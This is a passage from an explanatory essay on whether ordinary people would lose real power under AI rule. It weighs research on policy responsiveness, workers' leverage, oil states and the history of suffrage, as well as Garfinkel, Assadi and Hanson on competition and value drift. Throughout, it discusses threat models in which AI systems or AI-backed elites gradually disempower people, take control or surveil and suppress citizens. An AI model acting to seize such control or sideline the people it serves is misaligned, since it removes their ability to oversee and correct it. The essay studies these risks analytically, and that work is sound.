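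Enns also tested his correction on three simulated countries. One government responded equally to the poor and the affluent, another only to the affluent, and the third only to the poor. The corrected coefficients were about 0.3 for both groups in all three countries. He therefore concludes that the data cannot show whose preferences matter. He thinks the same of Gilens and Page's main model, because its results depend heavily on how much shared survey error one assumes. So the skeptic cannot rely on the figure of 0.03, but the correction does not prove that average citizens count as much as richer ones.

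The data also provide little evidence about the donors and bankers in Millidge's essay. Gilens and Page's affluent household had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn about as much as the equivalent household today. Gilens and Page defend using affluent households as a proxy for the very rich by citing a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. But similar opinions don't show which group has the influence. Gelman and Enns both expect influence to rise steeply among the very rich. Gelman adds that it has limits, since wealthy backers could not win Andrew Cuomo the recent election for mayor of New York.

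The very rich might also have most of their influence before anyone asks the public about a policy. One of Gelman's readers suggested that a policy reaches the agenda only if some faction of the top 1% supports it, and that the wider public then helps settle disputes among these factions. Gilens and Page's list is broader than what Congress seriously considers, so it would capture some of this influence, but only for ideas that pollsters thought worth asking about.

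### Evidence from Europe and from party politics

Researchers who applied Gilens's approach to Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, where parties depend less on private donors than in the United States, also found that policy follows the better-off more closely. If they are right, campaign money can't be the only reason richer people get their way. Who becomes a politician or who votes may also matter. But the Dutch and Norwegian studies used the same kind of comparison that Enns criticises, so they may have the same flaw.

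By contrast, taxes and public spending in the rich democracies have largely followed the economic interests of the middle class, and this has changed little as market incomes have become more unequal. People's economic interests are not the same as their opinions about particular bills, so both findings could be true. Enns also cites research, some of it from 2024, which finds that the result depends on the region, the policy and the party in power, and that policy sometimes follows middle-income people or even the poor most closely.

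Party may matter more than income. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and paid too little attention to partisan bias. A voter whose party is out of power may reasonably feel ignored, but she can hope the next election will change that.

### The public as a thermostat

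The public as a whole is easier to study, because its opinions differ a great deal from the positions of interest groups. Enns compared the two in Gilens's data and found coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for interest groups. He used a different kind of model, so these figures are not comparable with those above. This public includes the affluent, and the comparison still doesn't prove that opinion causes policy. But it doesn't support the idea that lobbying leaves public opinion with no role.

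Research on changes over time gives a better idea of how opinion might move policy. In 1995 Christopher Wlezien, one of Branham's co-authors, proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and signals for more heat or less. People may have no exact budget in mind but still feel that the government spends too little or too much on defence.

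Let P be the current level of policy and P* the level the public wants. The public's demand for change is R = P* − P. The model predicts that the government will raise P when R is positive, and that R will fall as P rises, because people have more of what they wanted.

Suppose the government spends $80 billion on defence and the public wants $100 billion. If the government closes half of the gap each year, spending rises to 90, then 95, then 97.5, while the demand for more falls from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If a new government overshoots and spends $130 billion, the public starts to call for cuts. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found that spending followed public preferences in the United States, Britain and Canada, and that demand for more spending fell as spending rose, though the strength of this pattern varied between policy areas.

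The model helps explain how people can have control together when hardly any of them could change a result alone. When a government goes too far, the public helps correct its course by demanding less. The model also explains why a responsive government can look unresponsive in a single poll, since few people ask for more once they have most of what they want.

The thermostat model doesn't show whether governments follow the rich or the poor, because the two groups' opinions tend to be similar. Politicians and interest groups also work hard to shape opinion, so they may influence the public demands that policy responds to. And the model works best for familiar programmes that people can want more or less of. It would not have helped anyone decide in advance whether smartphones should exist, and Millidge says nobody asked the median worker about changes of that sort.

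### Getting a policy and causing it

The dispute between Gilens and Enns is partly about the difference between getting the policy one wants and causing the government to adopt it. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns (2015) asked why middle-income Americans don't vote politicians out if politicians ignore them. He answered that they do about as well as they would if politicians followed their preferences and ignored those of the affluent. On 82% of the questions, support in the two groups was within 10 percentage points. On the rest, the correlation between the two groups' support was still 0.68, because the policies middle-income people liked most were usually the ones the affluent liked most too. He called this coincidental representation.

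Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that agreeing with policy is different from influencing it. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the practical stakes were small. Gilens had found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get policies they strongly favoured. But according to Enns, if the middle had done as well on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have changed, or 1.1% of all proposals.

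The skeptical reply rests on the factual premise that ordinary people have almost no power, which is a claim about whether they influence policy. Counting how often they get the policies they want can't prove or refute it. A group could win half the time because it happened to have powerful allies, or force concessions even though it usually loses. The evidence on the public's influence is much less certain than the evidence on how often it gets what it wants, so the premise remains unproved.

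The middle can do well under a government that listens only to the affluent because affluent Americans live in the same country as everybody else, grow old and fall ill as they do, and mostly want similar things from government. AI systems would not share human wants for any of these reasons, so coincidental representation gives the skeptic little reason to think everyone could do well under a government that listens to nobody. Somebody would have to make the AI systems want the right things, and keep them that way, without the help of voters who could object.

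Even a true coefficient of zero would not mean that elections make no difference. Gilens and Page compared proposals within a country that held elections throughout, so they could not measure how policy would differ without elections. If voters would destroy any party that proposed abolishing state pensions, no party proposes it and pollsters have little reason to ask about it. Voters then have a large influence on policy, but none of the 1,779 questions captures it.

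### People who have no free vote to lose

The skeptic's strongest case comes from outside the democracies. According to the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute's *Democracy Report 2025*, 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. A Chinese farmer cannot vote the Communist Party out of office. If a competent AI replaced the Party and kept him comfortable, he would lose no vote and might be better governed. The skeptic can argue that if most people are in his position, fear of AI rule is largely confined to the minority fortunate enough to live in democracies.

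The figure covers people in very different positions. V-Dem counts India as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democratic standards. Yet Indian voters took away the governing party's majority in 2024 and forced it to rely on coalition partners. Enns notes that rulers without competitive elections also pay some attention to public opinion. They do so partly because they depend on people's work and obedience, which the next section discusses.

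Under the skeptic's moral premise, how much AI rule wrongs people depends on how much power they lose. This implies that the most oppressed people would have the least to complain about, which is a good reason to doubt the premise. People who really have no say can also be wronged by being kept that way. Suppose a government imprisons a man without trial and later hands the keys to a private company. The company wrongs him by keeping him locked up, even though it takes no freedom that he still had. Similarly, an AI that replaced a dictator would continue to exclude his subjects from power, even if it treated them better.

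People under an autocracy also have something to lose, because their exclusion from power can end. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. A Spaniard born in 1940 grew up under Franco's dictatorship but could vote in a free general election in her thirties, in 1977.

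Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later found that about half of all regime changes in autocracies since the Second World War merely replaced one autocracy with another. Suppose, for illustration, that an autocracy has a 5% chance of falling each year and that half of such falls lead to democracy. The yearly chance of democracy is then 2.5%, and someone with 40 years left to live has a 64% chance (1 − 0.975^40) of seeing it. The chance is much lower under a regime as durable as the Chinese Communist Party, which has ruled since 1949, but it is still above zero. AI rule could eliminate it if the systems never died, quarrelled over the succession or lost control. On this view, the farmer has little power now, but under such rule he would also lose his hope of gaining more.

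### Whether people feel they have a say

Many people in democracies agree with the skeptic that they have little influence. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, which covered 30 of its mostly rich member countries, only 30% of people felt that their political system let people like them have a say in what the government does. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that about six in ten American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and that 55% wanted more control.

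A feeling of powerlessness is poor evidence of how much power someone has. Enns worries that headlines about politicians who listen only to the rich have made voters more disillusioned than the facts justify. This may discourage them from taking part, which would make their belief that they lack power partly self-fulfilling. The wish for more control is relevant to a different question, which is how much people would mind being ruled by AI. Millidge doubts that the median person would find it so bad, but many people who think they have little control over AI already dislike having so little.

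The US congressional elections of November 2026 gave voters a chance to act on their views about AI. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The Democrats won both houses, but the news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. It also thought that the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly, groups favouring more safety had done well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

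An issue that decides few races can still influence politicians, because they try to anticipate what might lose them the next race. So far the influence is visible in speeches and draft bills. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals before it to regulate the most advanced AI systems. American politicians have until late 2030 to give voters what they asked for in 2026, under the four-year rule that Gilens used to score policies.

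## The leverage people have because they are needed

A ruler who never holds an election still needs people to grow food, pay taxes and carry weapons. If enough of them refuse, he cannot govern. Several writers on AI think this need protects ordinary people better than their votes do, and that AI could end the need.

In the middle of the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has no eyes, hands or feet except those his subjects lend him. He thought they didn't need to fight the tyrant, because he would fall as soon as they stopped serving him. David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* argued that because the governed always outnumber their governors, governors have to rely on people's belief that they ought to obey or will gain by it. Hume allowed that a sultan of Egypt might drive his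 harmless subjects like animals, but said the sultan still had to win over his own soldiers.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a practical theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a government's power consists of things other people supply, such as labour, technical skill and the willingness of police to carry out orders. He listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, many of which, like strikes and boycotts, involve withholding these things.

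### How AI could end the dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to AI. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is voting or shopping. For example, a state that lives on taxes from wages benefits when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. This effect is called implicit alignment.

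In the economy, AI would weaken both kinds of protection. Once AI does a job better and more cheaply than a person, a firm that keeps human staff loses business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so their choices as consumers also have less influence.

Culture has always needed living people to pass it on. A creed that leaves its followers starving or childless tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a successful creed can be. If AI systems produce most culture and increasingly exchange it with one another, ideas could spread without doing people any good.

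A state could live on taxes from AI companies and use AI to run its offices, police its streets and fight its wars. It might still hold elections, but it would risk less by ignoring the voters, because it would no longer depend on them for money or to enforce its orders.

Losses in one area also make the others harder to defend. Suppose voters ask for a law to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from AI can spend money on lobbying against it and on persuading the public that human workers are slow and unsafe. If the law doesn't pass, the companies automate more jobs and have more money to spend the next time. This can happen without an AI plotting to seize power, and the paper argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

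David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, went further in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects governments to start to see their citizens as a nuisance. Most people today are too busy with their jobs to block roads all day, he said, but if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, a state might collapse unless it restricted protest. The state would also have less reason to let people move freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work. Wiblin saw a tension, because people with more free time and AI assistants would be better at making trouble than ever. Duvenaud agreed and said governments would crack down for that reason.

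People could lose their leverage without anyone becoming poorer. Suppose people's work accounts for 80 of every 100 units a country produces, and machines that run unattended produce the other 20. A general strike cuts output by 80%. Now suppose AI raises the unattended output from 20 to 720, while people go on producing and earning what they did before. A general strike now cuts output by only 10%, and the government can wait for it to end.

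The example assumes that the machines can run without the strikers. If the machines still need human technicians, a few thousand technicians could stop nearly everything. People's leverage therefore depends less on how much they produce than on how hard it is to do without them.

### What one person gains from everyone else's leverage

Millidge's median worker has no leverage of her own, because somebody nearly identical could replace her. But at present nobody could replace all the workers at once. She benefits from this even if she never goes on strike, and so does a pensioner who does no paid work. As with the shareholders' votes, her real loss would come when everyone's leverage disappeared together.

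However, much of what people gain from being useful is not power. When a state builds schools because it needs engineers, the pupils benefit without making the state do anything. A skeptic who assumes that AI rule would keep everyone comfortable can say that such benefits would continue for some other reason. The argument from dependence doesn't prove her wrong, but it makes her assumption harder to believe, because states that no longer needed people would lose one of the main reasons they have had for looking after them.

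But guaranteed comfort would not replace leverage, because, like the shareholders' dividends, it would cover only what people had thought to ask for. People who keep a country running can stop work to demand something new, provided they can act together.

### Work, violence and coordination

The software engineer Fernando Borretti tries to say exactly when they can. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, he proposes that a group has a say in the political order if it can use violence or withhold work, *and* can coordinate:

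Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, dispersed and illiterate, so they could rarely use this as leverage. Workers in industrial countries live close together and can read, and truck drivers can halt an economy by striking. Soviet citizens also did essential work, but the state watched and censored every means of communication they might have used to organise. Borretti fears that people will no longer be needed or able to organise, because AI could do the essential work and monitor each person constantly.

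Full employment would not necessarily preserve people's leverage, because they might work in jobs where a strike would do little harm. Some economists expect people to move into jobs where customers value the human touch, such as therapy, personal training and craft brewing. Borretti points out that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike.

He is right to insist on coordination, because being useful to powerful people is no protection by itself. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But the sugar planters of eighteenth-century Jamaica depended on enslaved people and still worked many of them to death, since they could buy more. Planters in the neighbouring French colony of Saint-Domingue had long needed enslaved people too, but slavery ended there only after enslaved people organised a revolt in 1791. They defeated the armies sent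 against them and founded Haiti.

Borretti also raises a difficulty for his own theory. Most people in rich countries now work in services, often far from anything vital, yet those countries have not become more authoritarian. He answers that a small part of the workforce can hold leverage on behalf of the rest. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, but workers in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. He isn't happy with this answer, because it is hard to falsify. If it is right, democracies could look healthy until AI replaces the last essential workers, and by then it would be too late to learn that the theory was correct.

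Researchers can test some of the theory's consequences without waiting for AI. If it is right, they should find that workers in vital industries are unusually good at forcing political change, that governments that don't need their citizens' money are less democratic, and that people won the vote when rulers feared or needed them.

### Strikes, marches and soldiers who refuse to shoot

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) records which social groups dominated mass movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were more likely to lead to democracy, and this held when the researchers accounted for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The researchers' summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), adds that peasant movements rarely led to democratic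 reforms.

This fits Borretti's condition, but it can't show which half made the difference, because industrial workers had unions and party networks as well as control over production. Peasants may also have wanted democracy less. *The Pillars of Protest*, by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, gives another explanation, that many peasants farm mainly to feed themselves, so a government loses little when they stop. This contradicts part of Borretti's explanation.

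The best-known evidence on resistance comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and aimed at something drastic, such as removing a government. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

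Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found similar overall success rates, 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. But the rate for nonviolent campaigns had fallen from a peak of 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% since 2010, and the rate for violent campaigns had fallen to 8%.

Successful campaigns often persuade a ruler's own supporters to stop obeying him. *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) recounts how police in Belgrade ignored an order in 2000 to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave power. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. This is Hume's point about the sultan's soldiers. But soldiers also like to end up on the winning side, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it.

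Rulers have learned from such cases. They purge officers whose loyalty they doubt, and some bring in foreign troops, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan did from Russia. Family ties to the protesters are unlikely to restrain foreign soldiers, and they can't restrain an armed drone.

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed most of the decline to changes in the campaigns. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers have also come to rely on marches, which are easy to arrange online, and to neglect strikes. A march on a Saturday afternoon may embarrass a government, but it withholds very little labour. By contrast, when hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike in February 2020 to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, the government shut all but three of the checkpoints.

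Even the earlier successes may not reflect a general rule. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the effect of mass mobilisation changed between 1900 and 2019. Mobilisation made a transition to democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but had no detectable effect before or after. For most of the twentieth century, it did make autocrats more likely to lose office, but that effect also faded around 2010. The recent decline is somewhat sensitive to individual cases and would look much weaker if about ten failed campaigns had led to democracy.

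Governments needed workers and soldiers in 1955 and 2018 as well as in 1989, so leverage can't fully explain the wave of new democracies. A skeptic can reasonably say that leverage has been a much less reliable route to democracy than Sharp's theory suggests. But these studies count open campaigns, so they miss the ruler who raises a bread subsidy because he fears a strike, and they can't show how he would behave if he had nothing to fear.

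### Governments that live on oil

Oil states give some idea of how a government behaves when it doesn't need to tax its people. Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the government. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis have remained comfortable, much as the skeptic would predict, but they had little means of stopping the emir.

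The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. When they followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, they found that greater reliance on oil or minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and started to keep most of the profits.

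If Andersen and Ross are right that what matters is whether the ruler controls the money, a future in which a few AI companies pay most of the taxes is worrying. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that existing institutions can survive a large income that depends little on most citizens' work.

Oil states are an imperfect comparison for an AI-run state. Their governments still need human soldiers and officials, so they depend on people more than an AI-run state might. They also need foreign workers, who make up most of Kuwait's population and do much of its hardest work. These workers can't vote, and the government can deport those who strike. They are more necessary to the economy than many citizens but have far less power, which again shows that doing essential work gives people little protection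 if they can't organise.

### How people won the vote

If rulers extended the vote because they feared or needed the people who received it, then the votes that the skeptic dismisses are partly a result of leverage. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that rulers acted out of fear. A threat of revolution may be gone by next year, and the poor have no reason to believe a promise that the rich will keep sharing their wealth after that. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because the poor can then set the taxes themselves.

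Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in other countries as a sign of how threatened each government felt, and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after such events. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, argue that the Russian Revolution of 1917 also frightened elites elsewhere into giving workers shorter hours and more generous social benefits.

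The argument that people gain leverage by being needed draws on the history of mass armies. Swedish campaigners before the First World War demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. But Prussia conscripted its young men throughout the nineteenth century and still gave the rich far more voting power than the poor until 1918. And the British reform excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells during the war.

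Both theories have trouble explaining women's suffrage. Adam Przeworski (2009) studied extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that the threat of revolution explains many extensions to poorer men, but that women more often gained the vote because parties wanted their support. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without threatening a revolution or fighting in a war. Leverage therefore explains part of the history, but argument and party competition also mattered.

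People might also keep the vote after losing the leverage that won it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites grant the vote precisely because it can outlast that leverage. Borretti thinks a democracy that no longer needed its voters would be fragile, because it would continue mainly out of habit. But he also ranks the inertia of existing institutions as the most likely reason his fears might not come true.

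### The comfortable aristocrat

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who calculated the value of a vote) compared people under AI to the descendants of aristocrats in a January 2025 comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, earlier and in more detail than Millidge did. The industrial revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats didn't have to become poorer and most other people became richer. He suggests that AI systems may also deserve moral consideration, in which case their rise could be good overall, as the rise of the commoners was.

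Barnett expects the law to protect people's property, much as it now protects retirees who live on their savings. He points out that any individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most of us don't fear that the rest of humanity will rob us. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the powerful can be safe.

Retirees' savings are safe partly because younger workers expect to grow old and want the same courts to protect their own savings. An AI system would not become an elderly human, so it would protect those savings only if its designers made it do so.

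The aristocrats had similar advantages. The manufacturers and merchants who overtook them also owned property and wanted strong laws to protect it. Aristocrats could invest in factories, sit on company boards or marry into the new fortunes. In 1895 the ninth Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress whose mother badly wanted a title for the family, and received a fortune in railway shares. One reader asked Barnett what humans would have to offer AIs that could do almost everything better. Barnett answered that humans could trade land, businesses and investments. But people can live on these only as long as somebody enforces their ownership.

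The comparison also relies on the luckier aristocrats. French revolutionaries guillotined many nobles, and the Bolsheviks took the Russian nobility's estates without compensation. Duvenaud finds even the English case worrying. English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see industry growing, but still missed most of the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

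Barnett and Millidge are right that a group can lose its dominance without its members becoming miserable. But the aristocrats who prospered after losing theirs lived in societies that still depended on human work, under laws that other people also needed, and they could join the class that replaced them. People under AI rule might have none of these advantages. Even a painless loss might also give ordinary citizens more to complain about than the aristocrats had, because they would lose their share in governing themselves rather than a privilege of ruling over others.

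### Losing power to a few people

Other critics accept that ordinary people could lose their leverage but doubt that AI systems would gain it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal response to the paper, points out that if AIs earn no wages, all the income goes to people who own capital, and if AIs do earn a lot, governments can tax them. It adds that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, extremely capable advisers to warn them of any danger, as long as their AI systems did what they wanted. It therefore argues that the danger comes mostly from misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people want, or from extreme power in a few human hands. Its rough guess is that either is about ten times more likely than a future in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI.

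This may be right about humanity as a whole, but it does little to help the median worker, who loses the ability to withhold essential labour whether twelve people or a million AI systems give the orders. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work), argues that such AI would reduce society's incentive to care about people and make existing powers harder to dislodge. The elite wouldn't need to seize power illegally, because they could let ordinary competition make everyone else unnecessary.

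The response also suggests that people can deal with the problem as it develops, because a slow process gives them time to understand it and they would have a strong incentive to stop it if they were all losing power. However, the same process would steadily reduce their ability to stop it. A general strike could halt automation while people do 80% of the work but might achieve nothing once they do 10%, so they would have to act before most of the harm was visible.

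The remaining disagreement is about how much freedom the people at the top would have. The response expects that such a small group could agree on limits to their rivalry, with AI helping them negotiate. Duvenaud thinks that whichever party wins an election won't be free to put its citizens first, because a government that does so will fall behind one that doesn't.

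## Whether anyone steers humanity's long-run course

If competition leaves even heads of government with few real choices, perhaps nobody controls where humanity is heading. Ben Garfinkel thinks that, in a fairly strong sense, nobody ever has. Ten thousand years ago, no one decided that farming would gradually replace hunting and gathering, that complex states would arise or that slavery would become common. No one chose the transition to the modern world either, or even really understood it while it was happening.

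Garfinkel's general claim is that no generation gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or societies drift a good deal at random. When competition is strong, people who reject a practice that makes their rivals stronger tend to lose to them. Random drift also takes societies somewhere nobody intended, as small accidental changes in customs and beliefs add up over the centuries.

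Garfinkel accepts that some groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. One of his readers added that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares about animal suffering on factory farms. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can be important and persistent, but he thinks technology and economics matter more over long periods. He guesses that if technology and economics had not changed, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much as it did from the average society of 10,000 BC.

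This gives the skeptic her most sweeping argument, that AI rule can't take away control no human ever had. But Garfinkel was objecting to a vague description of the danger, and he didn't conclude that there was no danger.

### Three clearer worries

Garfinkel suggests replacing "losing control of our future" with three more specific worries. If the arrival of AI goes badly, even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating well enough to make some features of it permanent.

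He points out that all three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. He compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed for political reasons that better engineering would not have solved.

He also uses the example of *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep people in pods and feed them a simulated life. These people may have nearly as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they certainly have much less control over their own lives. So even if nobody has ever controlled the long run, people can still lose a great deal of control over other things.

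If people under AI rule are comfortable and still run their own lives, as the skeptic supposes, they are not in the same position as the people in the pods, and they are probably not very dissatisfied. But they could still have missed the chance to take control of humanity's future, and being comfortable would not restore that chance.

### A future that competition decides

Assadi develops the argument about competition in more detail in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He calls a future *evolutionary* if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little unsatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

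Assadi's main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations. As their numbers grew, they fought the hunter-gatherers for land and usually won. The losers moved away, died or started farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

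AI systems might not steer the future either. If people could easily copy and modify digital minds, the ones that worked hardest could multiply at the expense of the rest, and their goals could gradually change. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they would stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete. AI systems might then make all the important decisions without any of them choosing where those decisions led. People would live under a process that neither they nor the AIs could correct.

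Assadi admits that modern societies often seem to escape competitive pressure. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably help their economies. But he suspects that this freedom is temporary. Modern people are rich enough to afford inefficient choices, but their descendants may not be if growth stops while the population keeps rising. Technology also changes too fast today for any one way of organising society to displace the others before conditions change again, but competition would have enough time to do this if technology stopped changing.

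### Three ways out

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give their users an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. It would have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition would still shape most of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. It might also be a tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a totalitarian world state could be unusually stable because there would be no freer country to compare it with.

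States could also coordinate without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves, without an outside power. States find this harder, because they can't easily prove how strong they are or bind themselves to keep a promise. New technology might help them do both, but it might also help them cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that looked sound but secretly gave false results. With the winning program, a country could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, and so take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

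The remaining possibility is that defence becomes much easier than attack, so a community can ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because, for thousands of years, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without any of these conditions. If that is right, then:

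P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't put numbers on these chances. For illustration, suppose they are 70%, 60% and 50%. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. He would also reduce the figure to allow for the chance that humans die out or uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If that chance is 20%, the minimum falls to 21% × 0.8, or about 17%.

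Someone who thought the three chances equal would have to put each below about 21.5% to get their product below 1%. She would have to be at least 78% sure of a world government, 78% sure of strong coordination if there were no world government, and 78% sure of a defensive advantage if there were neither. So Assadi has a good argument against anyone who is certain that humanity will choose its future, but he gives little support to a skeptic who is certain that it won't. On the illustrative figures, humanity could still have a 79% chance of choosing its future if it avoids extinction and an AI takeover.

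Humanity could also "choose" in this sense without most people having any say. If a group of humans set the goals of AI systems that then ran the world, Assadi would count that as a choice. An ordinary person might have no more influence over that group than over the spread of farming.

### Values that drift without AI

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who worry about AI are mostly worried about the future in general. He observes that human cultures vary enormously and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He expects both to change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. If they do, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours even if nobody builds another AI system. Some of those descendants may be alive at the same time as us and more powerful than we are.

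In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson discusses something close to AI rule. AI systems might slowly become richer than humans, who would have enough to live comfortably but would no longer be central to running civilization. Hanson notes that many critics would find this unacceptable even if the AIs had earned their position fairly, by the rules that now decide which humans run things. He accepts that people who fear endless change might want a central power to control it worldwide, but he thinks the fundamental problem would be the change, whether or not it came from AI.

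In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) makes a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would develop alien desires and kill everyone. He thinks their argument proves too much because it would apply equally to any descendants who changed through training or natural selection. Some people have told him that human desires are much less pliable than those of AI systems, but he thinks the difference is far smaller than they claim.

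Garfinkel does see a difference, because human biology at least strongly favours certain values and AI systems need not share that bias. His argument is the stronger one. People whose religions and politics have little in common still mostly love their children and hate being in pain. AI systems would care about such things only if something in their training made them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a different reply, which works even if Hanson is right about drift. Suppose human values would change, without AI, until our descendants built a world that was worthless by our standards. Carlsmith says people who care about the future would then have a reason to seek *more* control over it, rather than to accept losing what control they have.

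Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone would be glad to have been created with their own values, even people who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible. He thinks we should instead ask whether the Greeks, after thinking it over, would be glad too. If we could convince Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would agree that stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he doesn't think reasoning has had much to do with how values change.

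Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about shaping the values of future people, and he doesn't want to fix today's values forever. Still, his reply shows that even if nobody is steering humanity's course, it doesn't follow that nobody has anything to lose. If that course is heading towards disaster, people have more reason to want control over it, even if they have never had any.

To control humanity's future, ordinary people would also need somebody who could steer it. In *The End of Culture*, Hanson says that managing cultural drift would probably require more competent governance than any we now use on a large scale.

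### When people did choose

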